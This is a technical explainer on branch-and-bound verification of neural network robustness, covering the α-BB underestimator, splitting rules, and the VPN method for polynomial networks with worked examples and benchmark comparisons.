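The part's maximum gap is then at most $\tau$. If the program evaluates $f$ at the underestimator's minimiser, it gets a value at most $\tau$ above the part's lower bound, so it can discard the part. Always cutting the longest side brings every part down to this size after finitely many splits. For the quartic with $\tau = 0.01$, the required length is 0.141, and the search with fixed α stops at intervals of length 0.125.

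In verification, the distance of the true minimum margin $v^*$ from zero replaces the tolerance. If $v^*$ is positive, every part with a maximum gap below $v^*$ gets a positive bound. If $v^*$ is negative, the minimiser of the underestimator on the part with the lowest bound is a counterexample once that part's maximum gap is below $|v^*|$. The verifier can run forever only if $v^*$ is exactly zero, because the lower bounds may then approach zero from below while the sampled margins approach it from above. A practical verifier therefore needs a tolerance or a time limit, and has to report such a case as undecided.

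A finite number of iterations can still be very large. Kumar and Bajaj tested α-BB on their 130 benchmark problems, none with more than 20 variables. With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ and a limit of 1,000 iterations, it solved about 81% of them.

### The pile-up of small boxes near a minimum

Much of the search time goes to the region near the minimum, where values are so close to the best one that even a small gap stops the program from discarding a box. Du and Kearfott (1994) named this the cluster problem in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*.

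The convergence order determines how serious it is. Around a smooth interior minimum, $f$ rises roughly with the square of the distance, so the points where $f$ is within $\tau$ of its minimum value lie in a region whose radius is proportional to $\sqrt{\tau}$. With a bound of order one, the program may have to fill this region with boxes whose sides are proportional to $\tau$, and the number of boxes grows like $(1/\tau)^{n/2}$. With ten variables, a tolerance 100 times smaller could mean $10^{10}$ times as many boxes. With order two, the sides of the boxes are proportional to $\sqrt{\tau}$, so the number of boxes does not depend on the tolerance.

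A tighter tolerance $\tau$ still requires more levels of splitting. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) gives the total work as a constant times $\log(1/\tau)$ for order two, compared with a polynomial in $1/\tau$ for order one. For the quartic with fixed α, each extra level adds eight intervals and divides the remaining error by about four.

Even with second-order convergence, the number of boxes near the minimum may be exponential in the dimension $n$ in the worst case, a conclusion Kannan and Barton (2017) attribute to Neumaier. Wechsung and colleagues found that the number depends on how $K$ compares with $\lambda_1$, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimiser. If $K \le \lambda_1/8$, one box covers the critical region. Their estimate rises to $1 + 2n$ boxes for $K$ up to $\lambda_1/4$ and $1 + 2n^2$ for $K$ up to $3\lambda_1/8$, and it is exponential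 in $n$ for $K$ above $9\lambda_1/4$.

With $K = \tfrac14\alpha n$, avoiding the exponential estimate requires $\alpha \le 9\lambda_1/n$. For 784 variables and the smallest valid uniform α, this means the strongest downward curvature anywhere in the box must be less than 2.3% of the weakest upward curvature at the minimiser. Few functions are likely to meet this condition, although it is conservative because $\tfrac14\alpha n$ is only an upper bound on $K$.

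Recomputing α can end the pile-up. The function is convex near a minimum where $\lambda_1 > 0$, so α eventually becomes zero and the lower bound becomes exact if the eigenvalue bound approaches the true eigenvalue as the box shrinks. Gerschgorin's bound may not do this. For the quartic, recomputing α gives exact bounds on both sides of $x=1$ after a few cuts, and 15 intervals are enough for any tolerance.

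Wechsung and colleagues also assume that the minimiser is at the centre of its box. The quartic violates this assumption, since its minimiser at $x=1$ is on a cut and belongs to two intervals at every later level. In $n$ dimensions, a minimiser at a shared corner can belong to $2^n$ boxes. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) surveys a remedy, which is to construct a box around a local minimiser, prove that the box contains no other solution, and remove that box from the search. This analysis covers minima in the interior, but a network's lowest margin may be on a side of the image's box, where the minimum can have a different shape.

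### Choosing the variable to split

Cutting the longest side guarantees convergence, because no variable's range stays wide forever. With a uniform shift, this cut also reduces the maximum gap the most, since each variable contributes $\tfrac14\alpha(u_i-l_i)^2$ to that gap.

When each variable has its own shift, cutting the longest side of the box can be a poor choice. In the two-variable example from 1998, $x$ has the wider range, but $y$ has a much larger range-scaled shift. If the shifts stay fixed, cutting $x$ removes only 9% of the maximum gap, while cutting $y$ removes 66%. A better rule is to cut the variable with the largest $\alpha_i(u_i-l_i)^2$. A variable with a shift of zero contributes nothing to the gap, and Birgin and colleagues likewise never split a variable that appears only linearly.

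The second part of the 1998 paper offers four rules, which cog-imperial, an optimisation group at Imperial College London, describes in its software documentation:

- Cut the least reduced axis, meaning the variable whose current range is the largest fraction of its original range.
- Find the term with the largest maximum gap, and cut the least reduced of its variables.
- Do the same with the gap at the underestimator's minimiser instead of the maximum gap.
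- Add up the gaps of all the terms in which each variable appears, and cut the variable with the largest total.

The least reduced axis takes the least computation to find. If all of an image's pixels start with equal ranges, it is the longest side of the box. Birgin and colleagues print its formula with a minimum, but "least reduced" means a maximum. Following the printed formula would mean cutting the same variable repeatedly and leaving the others at full width, so the bound might never converge.

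The gap at the minimiser is often more informative than the maximum gap. Suppose the minimiser of $L$ has pixel $i$ at one end of its range. The quadratic term for that pixel is already zero there, and it remains zero after a cut. With α fixed, the half that contains the minimiser then has exactly the same lower bound as before, so cutting pixel $i$ achieves nothing for that half. A verifier that applies one quadratic to the whole margin has no separate terms to compare, but it can use the same idea and cut the variable with the largest

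$$\alpha_i\,(x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i)$$

at the minimiser. This takes almost no extra time, since the minimiser is already known. It should still cut the longest side from time to time, to make sure that every range eventually shrinks.

### Why splitting helps so little on images

Take 784 pixels with equal ranges and a uniform α. Each pixel contributes $1/784$ of the maximum gap, and halving its range removes three quarters of that contribution. One split therefore removes

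$$\frac{3}{4 \cdot 784} \approx 0.1\%$$

of the maximum gap, whatever the size of the adversary's budget. After 20 levels of splitting on different pixels there are more than a million parts, and the maximum gap in each is only 1.9% smaller. Dividing it by four takes 784 levels, which would mean $2^{784}$ parts if the verifier could discard none along the way.

The lower bound can improve only slightly faster than the maximum gap. Let $x_L$ be the minimiser of the underestimator on the first box. However the verifier splits the box, some part contains $x_L$. With α fixed, splitting a pixel can raise the underestimator at $x_L$ by at most that pixel's contribution, $1/784$ of the original maximum gap, no matter how often the verifier splits that pixel. If the first bound is below zero by 10% of the original maximum gap, the verifier must therefore split at least 79 different pixels before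 it can certify the part that contains $x_L$. If the other branches went equally deep, there would be about $6 \times 10^{23}$ parts.

The first box therefore settles most image cases. When it yields neither a positive lower bound nor a counterexample, splitting can settle the case in a reasonable time only if the first bound is just below zero, a few pixels account for most of the gap, or α falls quickly as the parts shrink. Extra computing time is usually better used to find a smaller α for the first box.

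Branch and bound works well for other networks with image inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) calls it the most effective complete verifier. But when a verifier for ReLU networks splits on a neuron, it removes all of that neuron's relaxation error, whereas α-BB has to divide the input box.

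## Certifying polynomial networks step by step

The first bound settles most image cases, so a verifier mainly needs a good α, which it must get from a Hessian that may have hundreds of millions of entries. Abad Rocamora and colleagues solved this problem for polynomial networks with VPN (Verification of Polynomial Networks), presented at NeurIPS in 2022. For one image and one rival class, VPN works as follows.

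1. Pass the limits of the box through the network to get an interval for every hidden unit and for every entry of its gradient.
2. Use these intervals to multiply the lower bounding Hessian by a vector, without ever writing the matrix down.
3. Repeat the multiplication until the estimate of the matrix's spectral radius ρ settles, and set α = ρ/2.
4. Run branch and bound with this α. Gradient descent on the margin looks for counterexamples, and gradient descent on the underestimator supplies the lower bounds.

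### The network and its derivatives

A general polynomial in hundreds of inputs has too many coefficients to learn one by one. For the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a polynomial of degree five has about 2.5 trillion. VPN applies to an architecture from Chrysos and colleagues that builds the polynomial out of far fewer weights. With $d$ inputs, $k$ hidden units and degree $N$, the network computes

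$$x^{(1)} = W_1^\top z, \qquad x^{(n)} = (W_n^\top z) * x^{(n-1)} + x^{(n-1)} \quad (n = 2,\dots,N), \qquad f(z) = Cx^{(N)} + b .$$

Each $W_n$ is a matrix of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each layer multiplies by the input once more, which raises the degree by one. The number of weights grows only linearly with the degree. An MNIST network with $N=5$ and $k=81$ has 318,340 parameters.

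Write $w_{n,i}$ for column $i$ of $W_n$. Hidden unit $i$ depends only on its own value in the layer before,

$$x_i^{(n)} = (1 + w_{n,i}^\top z)\,x_i^{(n-1)},$$

so its final value is a product of $N$ linear factors. The margin is a weighted sum of $k$ such products plus a constant. The weight of unit $i$ is $a_i = c_{ti} - c_{\gamma i}$, the difference between its weights in the scores of the correct class $t$ and the rival class $\gamma$.

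The product rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla x_i^{(n)} = x_i^{(n-1)}\,w_{n,i} + (1 + w_{n,i}^\top z)\,\nabla x_i^{(n-1)}, \qquad \nabla x_i^{(1)} = w_{1,i}.$$

Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

$$\nabla^2 x_i^{(n)} = \nabla x_i^{(n-1)}\,w_{n,i}^\top + w_{n,i}\,\big(\nabla x_i^{(n-1)}\big)^\top + (1 + w_{n,i}^\top z)\,\nabla^2 x_i^{(n-1)}, \qquad \nabla^2 x_i^{(1)} = 0.$$

The first layer is linear, so the recursion starts from a matrix of zeros. At each later layer it adds two outer products, each a column vector times a row vector. Each product has rank one, meaning its rows are all multiples of a single row. The Hessian of the margin is the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i \nabla^2 x_i^{(N)}$.

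### Interval bounds on the Hessian

For a degree-two network the Hessian is constant, because the gradients in its formula are just the weights $w_{1,i}$. From degree three upwards it varies with the input, and VPN bounds it with IBP. A positive weight takes the lower limit of its pixel and a negative weight takes the upper limit, so with $w^+$ for the positive part of $w$ and $w^-$ for the negative part,

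$$1 + w^{+\top}l + w^{-\top}u \;\le\; 1 + w^\top z \;\le\; 1 + w^{+\top}u + w^{-\top}l .$$

The program then follows the three recursions. It multiplies and adds intervals to bound the hidden units, uses those bounds for the gradients, and uses both for the Hessians.

Take a single unit of degree three with two inputs between 0.4 and 0.6:

$$x^{(1)} = z_2, \qquad x^{(2)} = (1+z_1)z_2, \qquad x^{(3)} = (1+z_2)(1+z_1)z_2 .$$

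The gradient of $x^{(2)}$ is $(z_2,\, 1+z_1)$, so its entries lie in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $[1.4, 1.6]$. The last layer has $w = (0,1)$. Its outer products contribute $[0.4,0.6]$ to the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian and $[2.8,3.2]$ to the second diagonal entry. The remaining term is $1+z_2$ times the Hessian of $x^{(2)}$, which has ones off the diagonal, so it adds $[1.4,1.6]$ there. The interval Hessian and the lower bounding Hessian are

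$$[H] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & [1.8,\,2.2] \\ [1.8,\,2.2] & [2.8,\,3.2]\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_H = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These intervals equal the true ranges. In a deeper network they are usually wider, because each pixel enters every factor. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that these errors accumulate from layer to layer, which makes high-degree networks difficult to verify.

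### Multiplying by a matrix that is too large to store

STL10 contains colour photographs of 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image has 27,648 inputs. The Hessian has the square of that many entries, about 764 million. The interval Hessian stores a lower and an upper bound for each entry, which takes about 6 gigabytes in single precision. A program that built it entry by entry would have to run the recursion on matrices of this size for every hidden unit, and repeat this for each image and rival class.

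The power method, which finds the spectral radius, never needs the individual entries. It needs only the product of the matrix with a given vector $v$. Write $\underline H$ and $\overline H$ for the matrices of lower and upper ends, and $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones. The definition of the lower bounding Hessian then gives

$$L_H v = \tfrac12\big(\underline H v + \overline H v\big) + \tfrac12\big(\underline H\mathbf 1 - \overline H\mathbf 1\big) * v .$$

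Multiplying the outer product $p\,w^\top$ by $v$ takes about $2d$ multiplications instead of $d^2$, because a program can first compute the number $w^\top v$ and then scale $p$ by it.

The last term of the Hessian recursion multiplies an interval for $1 + w^\top z$ by an interval matrix. The lower end of each entry is the smallest of four products, and which product is smallest can differ between entries, so the matrix of lower ends need not be a short sum of outer products. VPN avoids this problem by postponing the multiplication. It carries the factor down to the next layer as an interval $\delta$ and multiplies the gradient vector by $\delta$ before forming any outer product.

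For one unit, let $p$ and $q$ be the lower and upper ends of $\delta\,\nabla x_i^{(n-1)}$, and write $w$ for $w_{n,i}$. The matrix of lower ends of $\delta\,\nabla^2 x_i^{(n)}$, times $v$, is

$$p\,(w^{+\top}v) + q\,(w^{-\top}v) + w^+(p^\top v) + w^-(q^\top v) \;+\; \underline{\big[\delta'\,\nabla^2 x_i^{(n-1)}\big]}\,v, \qquad \delta' = \delta\,(1 + w^\top z).$$

For the upper ends, $p$ and $q$ swap places and the last bracket takes its upper end. The formula works because the weights are exact numbers, so in the lower matrix a positive weight always pairs with $p$ and a negative one with $q$. The recursion starts at layer $N$ with $\delta = a_i$ and stops after layer 2, since the first layer has no curvature. The intervals remain valid if the multiplication is postponed, but they can be somewhat wider, because interval arithmetic may give $\delta A + \delta B$ a larger range than $\delta(A+B)$.

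The published pseudocode has a misprint in the line that fetches the gradient bounds. It refers to layer $n$, but the formula uses layer $n-1$.

One product $L_H v$ takes time proportional to $N \cdot d \cdot k$. For a degree-four network with 25 hidden units on STL10, $N \cdot d \cdot k$ is about 2.8 million, which is 1/276 of the number of entries in the Hessian. The advantage shrinks as $N \cdot k$ approaches $d$. In the MNIST network with degree five and 81 hidden units, $N \cdot k$ is 405 and $d$ is 784. A program can further reduce the work by computing the gradient bounds once and reusing them, since they do not depend on $v$. The vector $\underline H\mathbf 1 - \overline H\mathbf 1$ does not depend on $v$ either, but the pseudocode recomputes it for every product.

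### From the spectral radius to α

The power method starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix, rescaling it to length one each time. The component along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue grows fastest, so the vector turns towards that eigenvector and the factor by which each multiplication changes its length approaches ρ. VPN multiplies twice before comparing the new vector with the old one, because a single multiplication reverses the vector if the dominant eigenvalue is negative, and the difference between the two would never become small. VPN stops when the vector changes by less than $10^{-6}$.

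No eigenvalue can be below $-\rho$, so

$$-\rho(L_H) \;\le\; \lambda_{\min}(L_H) \;\le\; \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 g(z)\big) \quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the box},$$

and $\alpha = \rho/2$ is large enough, provided that the power method has run long enough to reach ρ.

This choice makes $\alpha$ larger than necessary when the strongest curvature is upwards. In the degree-three example, $L_H$ has the eigenvalues $-1.24$ and $3.64$. The smallest eigenvalue gives $\alpha = 0.62$, close to the exact value of 0.60, but ρ/2 is 1.82, which makes the maximum gap almost three times as large. If the margin is convex, as $z_1 + z_1^2$ is, no shift is necessary, but ρ/2 is still positive, so the underestimator lies below the margin.

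A second run of the power method, on the matrix $\rho I - L_H$, would remove the loss. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its largest eigenvalue is $\rho - \lambda_{\min}(L_H)$, so subtracting that value from $\rho$ gives the smallest eigenvalue of $L_H$. The second run can use the same fast products, so finding $\alpha$ takes about twice as long if both runs need equally many steps. The extra time could be worthwhile because $\alpha$ applies to every part of the box.

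For degree-two networks, swapping the correct class and the rival reverses the sign of every Hessian eigenvalue but leaves ρ unchanged. So for any pair of classes, ρ/2 is the smallest valid uniform shift in at least one of the two orderings.

### One shift per pixel

VPN also has a version with separate shifts, based on the scaled Gerschgorin formula. The formula needs the largest absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. Let $M(\cdot)$ replace every interval by its largest absolute value. Then

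$$M\big(\nabla^2 x_i^{(n)}\big) \;\le\; M\big(\nabla x_i^{(n-1)}\big)\,|w|^\top + |w|\,M\big(\nabla x_i^{(n-1)}\big)^\top + M(1 + w^\top z)\; M\big(\nabla^2 x_i^{(n-1)}\big),$$

which again expands into a sum of outer products. VPN uses the entries of $B = \sum_i |a_i|\,M(\nabla^2 x_i^{(N)})$ as upper bounds on these absolute values. A program can find all the row sums in the formula by multiplying $B$ by the vector of scaling numbers once and subtracting the diagonal terms. It does not need the power method, so this version computes its shifts faster than the uniform one. (One sentence in the 2022 paper has the ratio of the scaling numbers upside down. When all pixels have equal ranges and range scaling makes these numbers equal, the mistake has no effect.)

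The weakness of $B$ comes from its absolute values. The margin's weights $a_i$ can be positive or negative, so the curvatures of different hidden units often cancel in the true Hessian, but in $B$ they can only add up. The uniform version keeps the signs, and for degree two it preserves all of the cancellation because the intervals have zero width.

### The search

Once α is available, VPN runs a simple branch-and-bound loop. It picks the part of the input region with the lowest lower bound and halves it along its widest interval. It then runs projected gradient descent on each half, minimizing the margin for the upper bound and the underestimator $L$ for the lower bound. Neither descent needs second derivatives, because the gradient of $L$ is the gradient of the margin plus $\alpha(2z_i - l_i - u_i)$ for each pixel $i$.

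VPN checks the incorrect classes in decreasing order of their scores on the original image. If the image is not robust, the runner-up is the class most likely to score higher than the correct one, so the search often ends with the first class checked.

The search also stops if the lower and upper bounds on the minimum come within $10^{-6}$ of each other before it has found a counterexample or certified every part. The pseudocode then reports the image as robust if the upper bound is positive. This answer does not prove robustness, because the lower bound may still be slightly negative.

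As printed, the pseudocode also halves the box before computing any bound. Bounding the whole box first would save two descents whenever that first bound is conclusive.

VPN computes α once per problem, where a problem is one image with one rival class, and reuses it for every part of the box. A degree-two network requires even fewer computations, because its Hessian depends on neither the image nor ε, and swapping the two classes doesn't change ρ. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so 45 values of α are enough for every image in a data set.

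Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that both this search and a version with IBP bounds converge to the true minimum. In practice, the two differ in how many parts they have to examine. The search isn't limited to polynomial networks and works for any twice-differentiable classifier with a valid α.

### A certificate for a network with two inputs

A network with degree two, two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand. Its margin is

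$$g(z) = (1+z_1)z_2 - 0.8\,(1+z_2)z_1 + 0.1 .$$

The first hidden unit has $w_{1,1} = (0,1)$ and $w_{2,1} = (1,0)$, and the second has the same two vectors in the opposite order. The units have weights $1$ and $-0.8$ in the margin, respectively. The original image is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the margin is 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the box is $[0.4,0.6]^2$.

Each hidden unit has the Hessian with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. The weighted sum is

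$$H = (1 - 0.8)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.2\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The intervals have no width, so $L_H = H$, which has eigenvalues $0.2$ and $-0.2$. If the power method starts from $(0.6, 0.8)$, one multiplication and rescaling gives $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the next gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ again. A program that compared the vector after every multiplication would never stop, but one that compared it after every two would stop at the first comparison. This gives ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.1. Using ρ instead of the smallest eigenvalue doesn't make α larger here, because the two eigenvalues have the same size.

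The underestimator is

$$L(z) = g(z) + 0.1(z_1-0.4)(z_1-0.6) + 0.1(z_2-0.4)(z_2-0.6) = 0.1(z_1+z_2)^2 - 0.9z_1 + 0.9z_2 + 0.148 .$$

Everywhere in the box, $L$ falls as $z_1$ rises and as $z_2$ falls. Its minimum is therefore in the corner $(0.6, 0.4)$, where

$$L = 0.1 - 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.148 = 0.068 .$$

The bound is positive, so no permitted change makes the rival class score higher. The bound is also exact, because the underestimator equals the margin at the corners of the box. Even at the centre, the gap between the two is only 0.002.

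IBP fails on the same box. Both products, $(1+z_1)z_2$ and $(1+z_2)z_1$, range from $1.4 \times 0.4 = 0.56$ to $1.6 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. The lower bound on the margin is

$$0.56 - 0.8\times 0.96 + 0.1 = -0.108 .$$

To reach this value, the first product would need both inputs at 0.4 while the second had both at 0.6. When one image has to supply the inputs for both, the products rise and fall together and their difference changes much less. Expanding the margin makes the cancellation visible:

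$$g(z) = 0.1 - 0.8z_1 + z_2 + 0.2z_1z_2 .$$

Most of the term $z_1z_2$ has disappeared. Applying IBP to this form gives a lower bound of 0.052, which certifies the image, so the problem comes from following the network's order of operations. The polynomial of a real network usually has too many coefficients to expand.

The size of the loss depends on slopes as well as curvature. At the centre of the box, the gradient of the first product is $(0.5, 1.5)$ and that of the weighted second product is $(-1.2, -0.4)$. The margin's gradient is their sum, $(-0.7, 1.1)$, so moving each input by up to ε can lower the margin by about $1.8ε$. IBP adds the absolute slopes of the two products and allows for a drop of about $3.6ε$. In a network with dozens of hidden units, it adds the absolute slopes of all of them. α-BB evaluates the margin itself, so it uses the exact slopes. It uses intervals only for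 the curvature, and the resulting error shrinks with the square of ε.

| Method | Lower bound at ε = 0.1 | Largest ε certified (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP through the network | $-0.108$ | 0.069 |
| IBP on the expanded polynomial | 0.052 | 0.126 |
| α-BB, uniform shift of 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.136 |
| α-BB, separate shifts of 0.9 | 0.068 | 0.136 |
| True minimum | 0.068 | 0.136 |

At ε = 0.14, descent on the margin ends at $(0.64, 0.36)$, where the margin is about $-0.006$, so this point is a counterexample.

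The separate shifts in the table are nine times the uniform one because the formula adds the weights 1 and 0.8 instead of subtracting them. This raises the maximum gap from 0.002 to 0.018. The bound is unaffected only because the minimiser is in a corner, where the gap is zero for any shifts.

With splitting, IBP can also certify the box at ε = 0.1. It needs four cuts and ends with five parts.

### Nested, stacked and convolutional networks

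The appendix to the VPN paper extends the method to three other architectures. In a nested network, each layer mixes the hidden units before multiplying by the input:

$$x^{(n)} = (W_n^\top z) * \big(S_n^\top x^{(n-1)} + b_n\big).$$

The matrix $S_n$ holds the mixing weights and $b_n$ is a vector of constants. The Hessian of unit $i$ becomes

$$\nabla^2 x_i^{(n)} = w_{n,i}\,m_i^\top + m_i\,w_{n,i}^\top + (w_{n,i}^\top z)\sum_{j=1}^k s_{ji}\,\nabla^2 x_j^{(n-1)}, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j=1}^k s_{ji}\,\nabla x_j^{(n-1)} .$$

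It still consists of outer products, so fast multiplication remains possible. However, the units are no longer independent of each other. The interval weight that the program passes down to a unit now includes contributions from every unit in the layer above, which adds on the order of $k^2$ operations per layer.

Stacked networks feed the output of one polynomial into another. Two polynomials of degree two give a network of degree four, which is a cheap way to reach high degrees. Let $x$ be the output of the first polynomial, $y_i$ an output of the second, and $J$ the matrix of first derivatives of $x$ with respect to the input $z$. The chain rule gives

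$$\nabla^2_{zz}\,y_i = \sum_{j=1}^k \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\,\nabla^2_{zz}\,x_j + J^\top\big(\nabla^2_{xx}\,y_i\big)J .$$

Here Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the eigenvalues term by term instead of forming one lower bounding Hessian for the whole network:

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2_{zz}\,y_i\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^k \lambda_{\min}\Big(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\nabla^2_{zz}\,x_j\Big) - \rho\big(\hat J\hat J^\top\big)\,\rho\big(L_H(\nabla^2_{xx}\,y_i)\big).$$

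The matrix $\hat J$ contains the largest absolute value of each entry of $J$ over the box. The two matrices in the last term have only $k$ rows and columns, so they are easy to store even when the input is a large image. The bound is probably much looser than the one for a single polynomial. It adds up the worst curvature of each hidden unit as if all the worst cases shared one direction, and the last term combines the largest stretching by the first polynomial with the largest curvature of the second.

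Convolutional polynomial networks replace each $W_n^\top z$ with a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position of the image. A convolution is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplying by a weight matrix whose entries are mostly zero. These networks are therefore polynomial networks of the original kind, and VPN applies to them without change.

However, the number of hidden units can become very large. A convolution with 32 filters that moves two pixels at a time turns a 32 by 32 image into 8,192 hidden values. For a colour image of this size and degree two, $N \cdot d \cdot k$ is then about 50 million, more than five times the number of entries in the Hessian. The method remains practical because most entries in the hidden units' gradients are zero. A 5 by 5 filter covers only 75 of the 3,072 inputs, and since every layer of this network convolves the original image,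 the gradient of each hidden unit has at most 75 non-zero entries. A program that skips the zeros needs about 1.2 million operations instead of 50 million.

The name "polynomial network" also covers a different design, in which each hidden unit raises a weighted sum of its inputs to a fixed power. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) certify such networks without an underestimator. They compute the distance from the image to the nearest point where two classes have equal scores. That point satisfies a system of polynomial equations, which they solve by homotopy continuation. The program starts from a simple system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into the required one, and tracks every solution, including the complex ones. The shortest distance among the real solutions is the exact radius within which the classification cannot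 change.

This avoids the gap of α-BB, but the upper bound on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. The radius is also a Euclidean distance, which suits attacks with a limited total size better than attacks that may change every pixel a little. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to ε, the corners of the resulting box are $28ε$ from its centre, so a certificate with radius $r$ covers the whole box only if ε is less than $r/28$.

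## What the tests on polynomial networks found

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested VPN on the labelled image collections MNIST, STL10 and CIFAR10, whose colour photographs have 3,072 inputs each. They tried to verify the images that the network classified correctly among the first 1,000 test images in each collection. The time limit was 60 seconds for each rival class, or 120 seconds in one comparison, on a single V100 graphics card with 32 GB of memory. VPN checks the time only at the end of a round of splitting, so a slow round can exceed the limit.

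The results include the verified accuracy and an upper bound on it, which counts the images that VPN left undecided as robust. The difference between the two percentages is therefore the share of undecided images. No sound verifier could score above the upper bound on the same network.

### Gurobi on networks of degree two

Gurobi is a commercial optimisation program that can find the global minimum of a quadratic function, even a non-convex one. The margin of a degree-two polynomial network is quadratic, so Gurobi can solve every case exactly given enough time and memory. The networks in this comparison had 16 hidden units.

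| Data set | ε | VPN, average seconds | Gurobi, average seconds | Left undecided by VPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.013 | 1.78 | 15.13 | 0 of 961 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.43 | 6.25 | 12 of 961 |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 1.50 | 4.47 | 16 of 961 |
| CIFAR10 | 1/255 | 1.00 | 250.07 | 0 of 460 |
| CIFAR10 | 4/255 | 0.92 | 87.93 | 5 of 460 |
| STL10 | 1/255 | 3.61 | out of memory | 3 of 362 |

Gurobi has to store the whole matrix of quadratic coefficients, which has 9.4 million entries for CIFAR10 and 81 times as many for STL10. VPN's fast products avoid storing it, and with 16 hidden units each product takes on the order of 98,000 operations for CIFAR10. The timings favour VPN in one respect, because Gurobi ran until it converged to the minimum, whereas VPN stops once it has determined whether the minimum is positive.

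Gurobi's exact answers also help explain VPN's failures. Gurobi could run on three of the tests in which VPN left images undecided, 33 images in all. If the two programs agreed on all the other images, 20 of the 33 have a counterexample that VPN's gradient descent failed to find, and the other 13 are robust but VPN's lower bound failed to prove it.

### IBP and zonotopes on convolutional networks

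The next comparison kept the network fixed and changed the method for computing the lower bound. The alternatives were IBP and DeepT-Fast, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021 for certifying transformers. DeepT-Fast encloses the network's values in zonotopes. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between $-1$ and 1, so it captures how quantities vary together, which IBP does not.

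IBP could not verify a single image on any network at any ε. The other verified accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Network | ε | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Upper bound | VPN, average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.015 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 50 |
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.026 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 69 |
| CIFAR10, degree 2 | 1/255 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 136 |
| CIFAR10, degree 2 | 2/255 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 89 |
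| CIFAR10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 275 |
| CIFAR10, degree 4 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 224 |
| STL10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 2,481 |

VPN came within two or three percentage points of the upper bound in every row except the degree-four CIFAR10 network at 2/255, where it left 14% of the images undecided. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, gradient descent found a counterexample for every correctly classified image, so no method could verify any of them.

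The tighter bounds take much longer to compute. DeepT-Fast took between 2 and 4 seconds in the two MNIST rows and 26 seconds on STL10, where VPN took 2,481 seconds, or about 41 minutes. With a limit of 120 seconds for each of the nine rival classes, VPN should have finished within 18 minutes, so some rounds must have run far past the limit. On STL10, the weight matrix that replaces each convolution has about a billion entries, which probably contributes to the long running time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues stopped after 360 STL10 images.

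They also compared the lower bounds without splitting, on MNIST networks with 25 hidden units and degrees from two to seven. For small ε, the α-BB bounds were the tightest at every degree. IBP gave tighter bounds only when both the degree and ε were high. Below degree five, the uniform shift gave tighter bounds than separate shifts, as expected, since the formula for separate shifts ignores cancellation between hidden units.

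### An indirect comparison with β-CROWN

β-CROWN was a leading verifier for ReLU networks at the time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained polynomial networks with about as many parameters as the ReLU networks in its standard tests. They write the size of a polynomial network as its degree times its number of hidden units, so a 5×81 network has degree five and 81 hidden units. For ReLU networks the numbers are layers and neurons per layer. Each result below is the verified accuracy followed by its upper bound, in percent.

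| Data set | ReLU network | β-CROWN | Polynomial network | VPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×100 | 69.9 of 84.2 | 5×30 | 24.7 of 81.1 |
| MNIST | 6×200 | 77.4 of 90.1 | 5×81 | 88.0 of 91.1 |
| MNIST | 9×100 | 62.0 of 82.0 | 8×24 | 0.0 of 80.2 |
| MNIST | 9×200 | 73.5 of 91.1 | 8×70 | 0.6 of 91.6 |
| CIFAR10 | small convolutional | 46.3 of 48.1 | degree 2 | 15.7 of 16.1 |
| CIFAR10 | large convolutional | 51.6 of 55.0 | degree 4 | 9.4 of 16.3 |

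VPN did better than β-CROWN only on the 5×81 network, at ε = 0.015. At degree eight it verified almost none of the images, even though gradient descent found no counterexample for more than 80% of them.

The comparison is indirect because the two verifiers never ran on the same network, so a difference in verified accuracy can come from the verifier, the architecture or the training. The β-CROWN figures come from its 2021 paper, so the hardware and time limits may also differ. The fully connected networks give the fairest comparison, since their upper bounds are close to those of their ReLU counterparts. The convolutional polynomial networks are much less robust than their ReLU counterparts. On MNIST, the degree-two network has an upper bound of 12.1%, compared with 73.2% for the small ReLU network, so even a perfect verifier would have scored poorly on it.

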